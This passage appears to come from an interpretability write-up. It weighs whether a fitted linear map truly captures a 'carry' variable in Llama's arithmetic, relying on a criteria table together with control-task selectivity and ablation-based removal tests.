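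| Coordinates fixed first | Yes | Sparse autoencoder features scored even lower than neurons for the carry |
| Normal range | Unclear | Edits leave the region of the plane where the prompts lie, but might look normal in the full activation |
| Removal | Yes, unless other parts compensate | Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent |
| Trained clusters | Not applicable | Llama's training did not assign the carry a cluster |

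A researcher who checked only that the map was linear, simple and accurate on new sums would have accepted it. An accuracy-complexity curve would even have been evidence for the map, since four extra numbers improve the fit from poor to good.

A rule that allows only rotations excludes the map at the first step, but for a reason that has little to do with parasites. The rule could also exclude a genuine carry whose reading and writing directions differ.

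The control task is more informative. The maps for 1 to 9 all worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time, so even a perfect score for 10 would give a selectivity of at most 3.4 points. This low selectivity doesn't show that Llama lacks a carry. If Llama used one, a flexible map could probably still make Llama add 3, and the selectivity would be just as low. The removal test counts more directly against the map, because it checks whether Llama needs the subspace.
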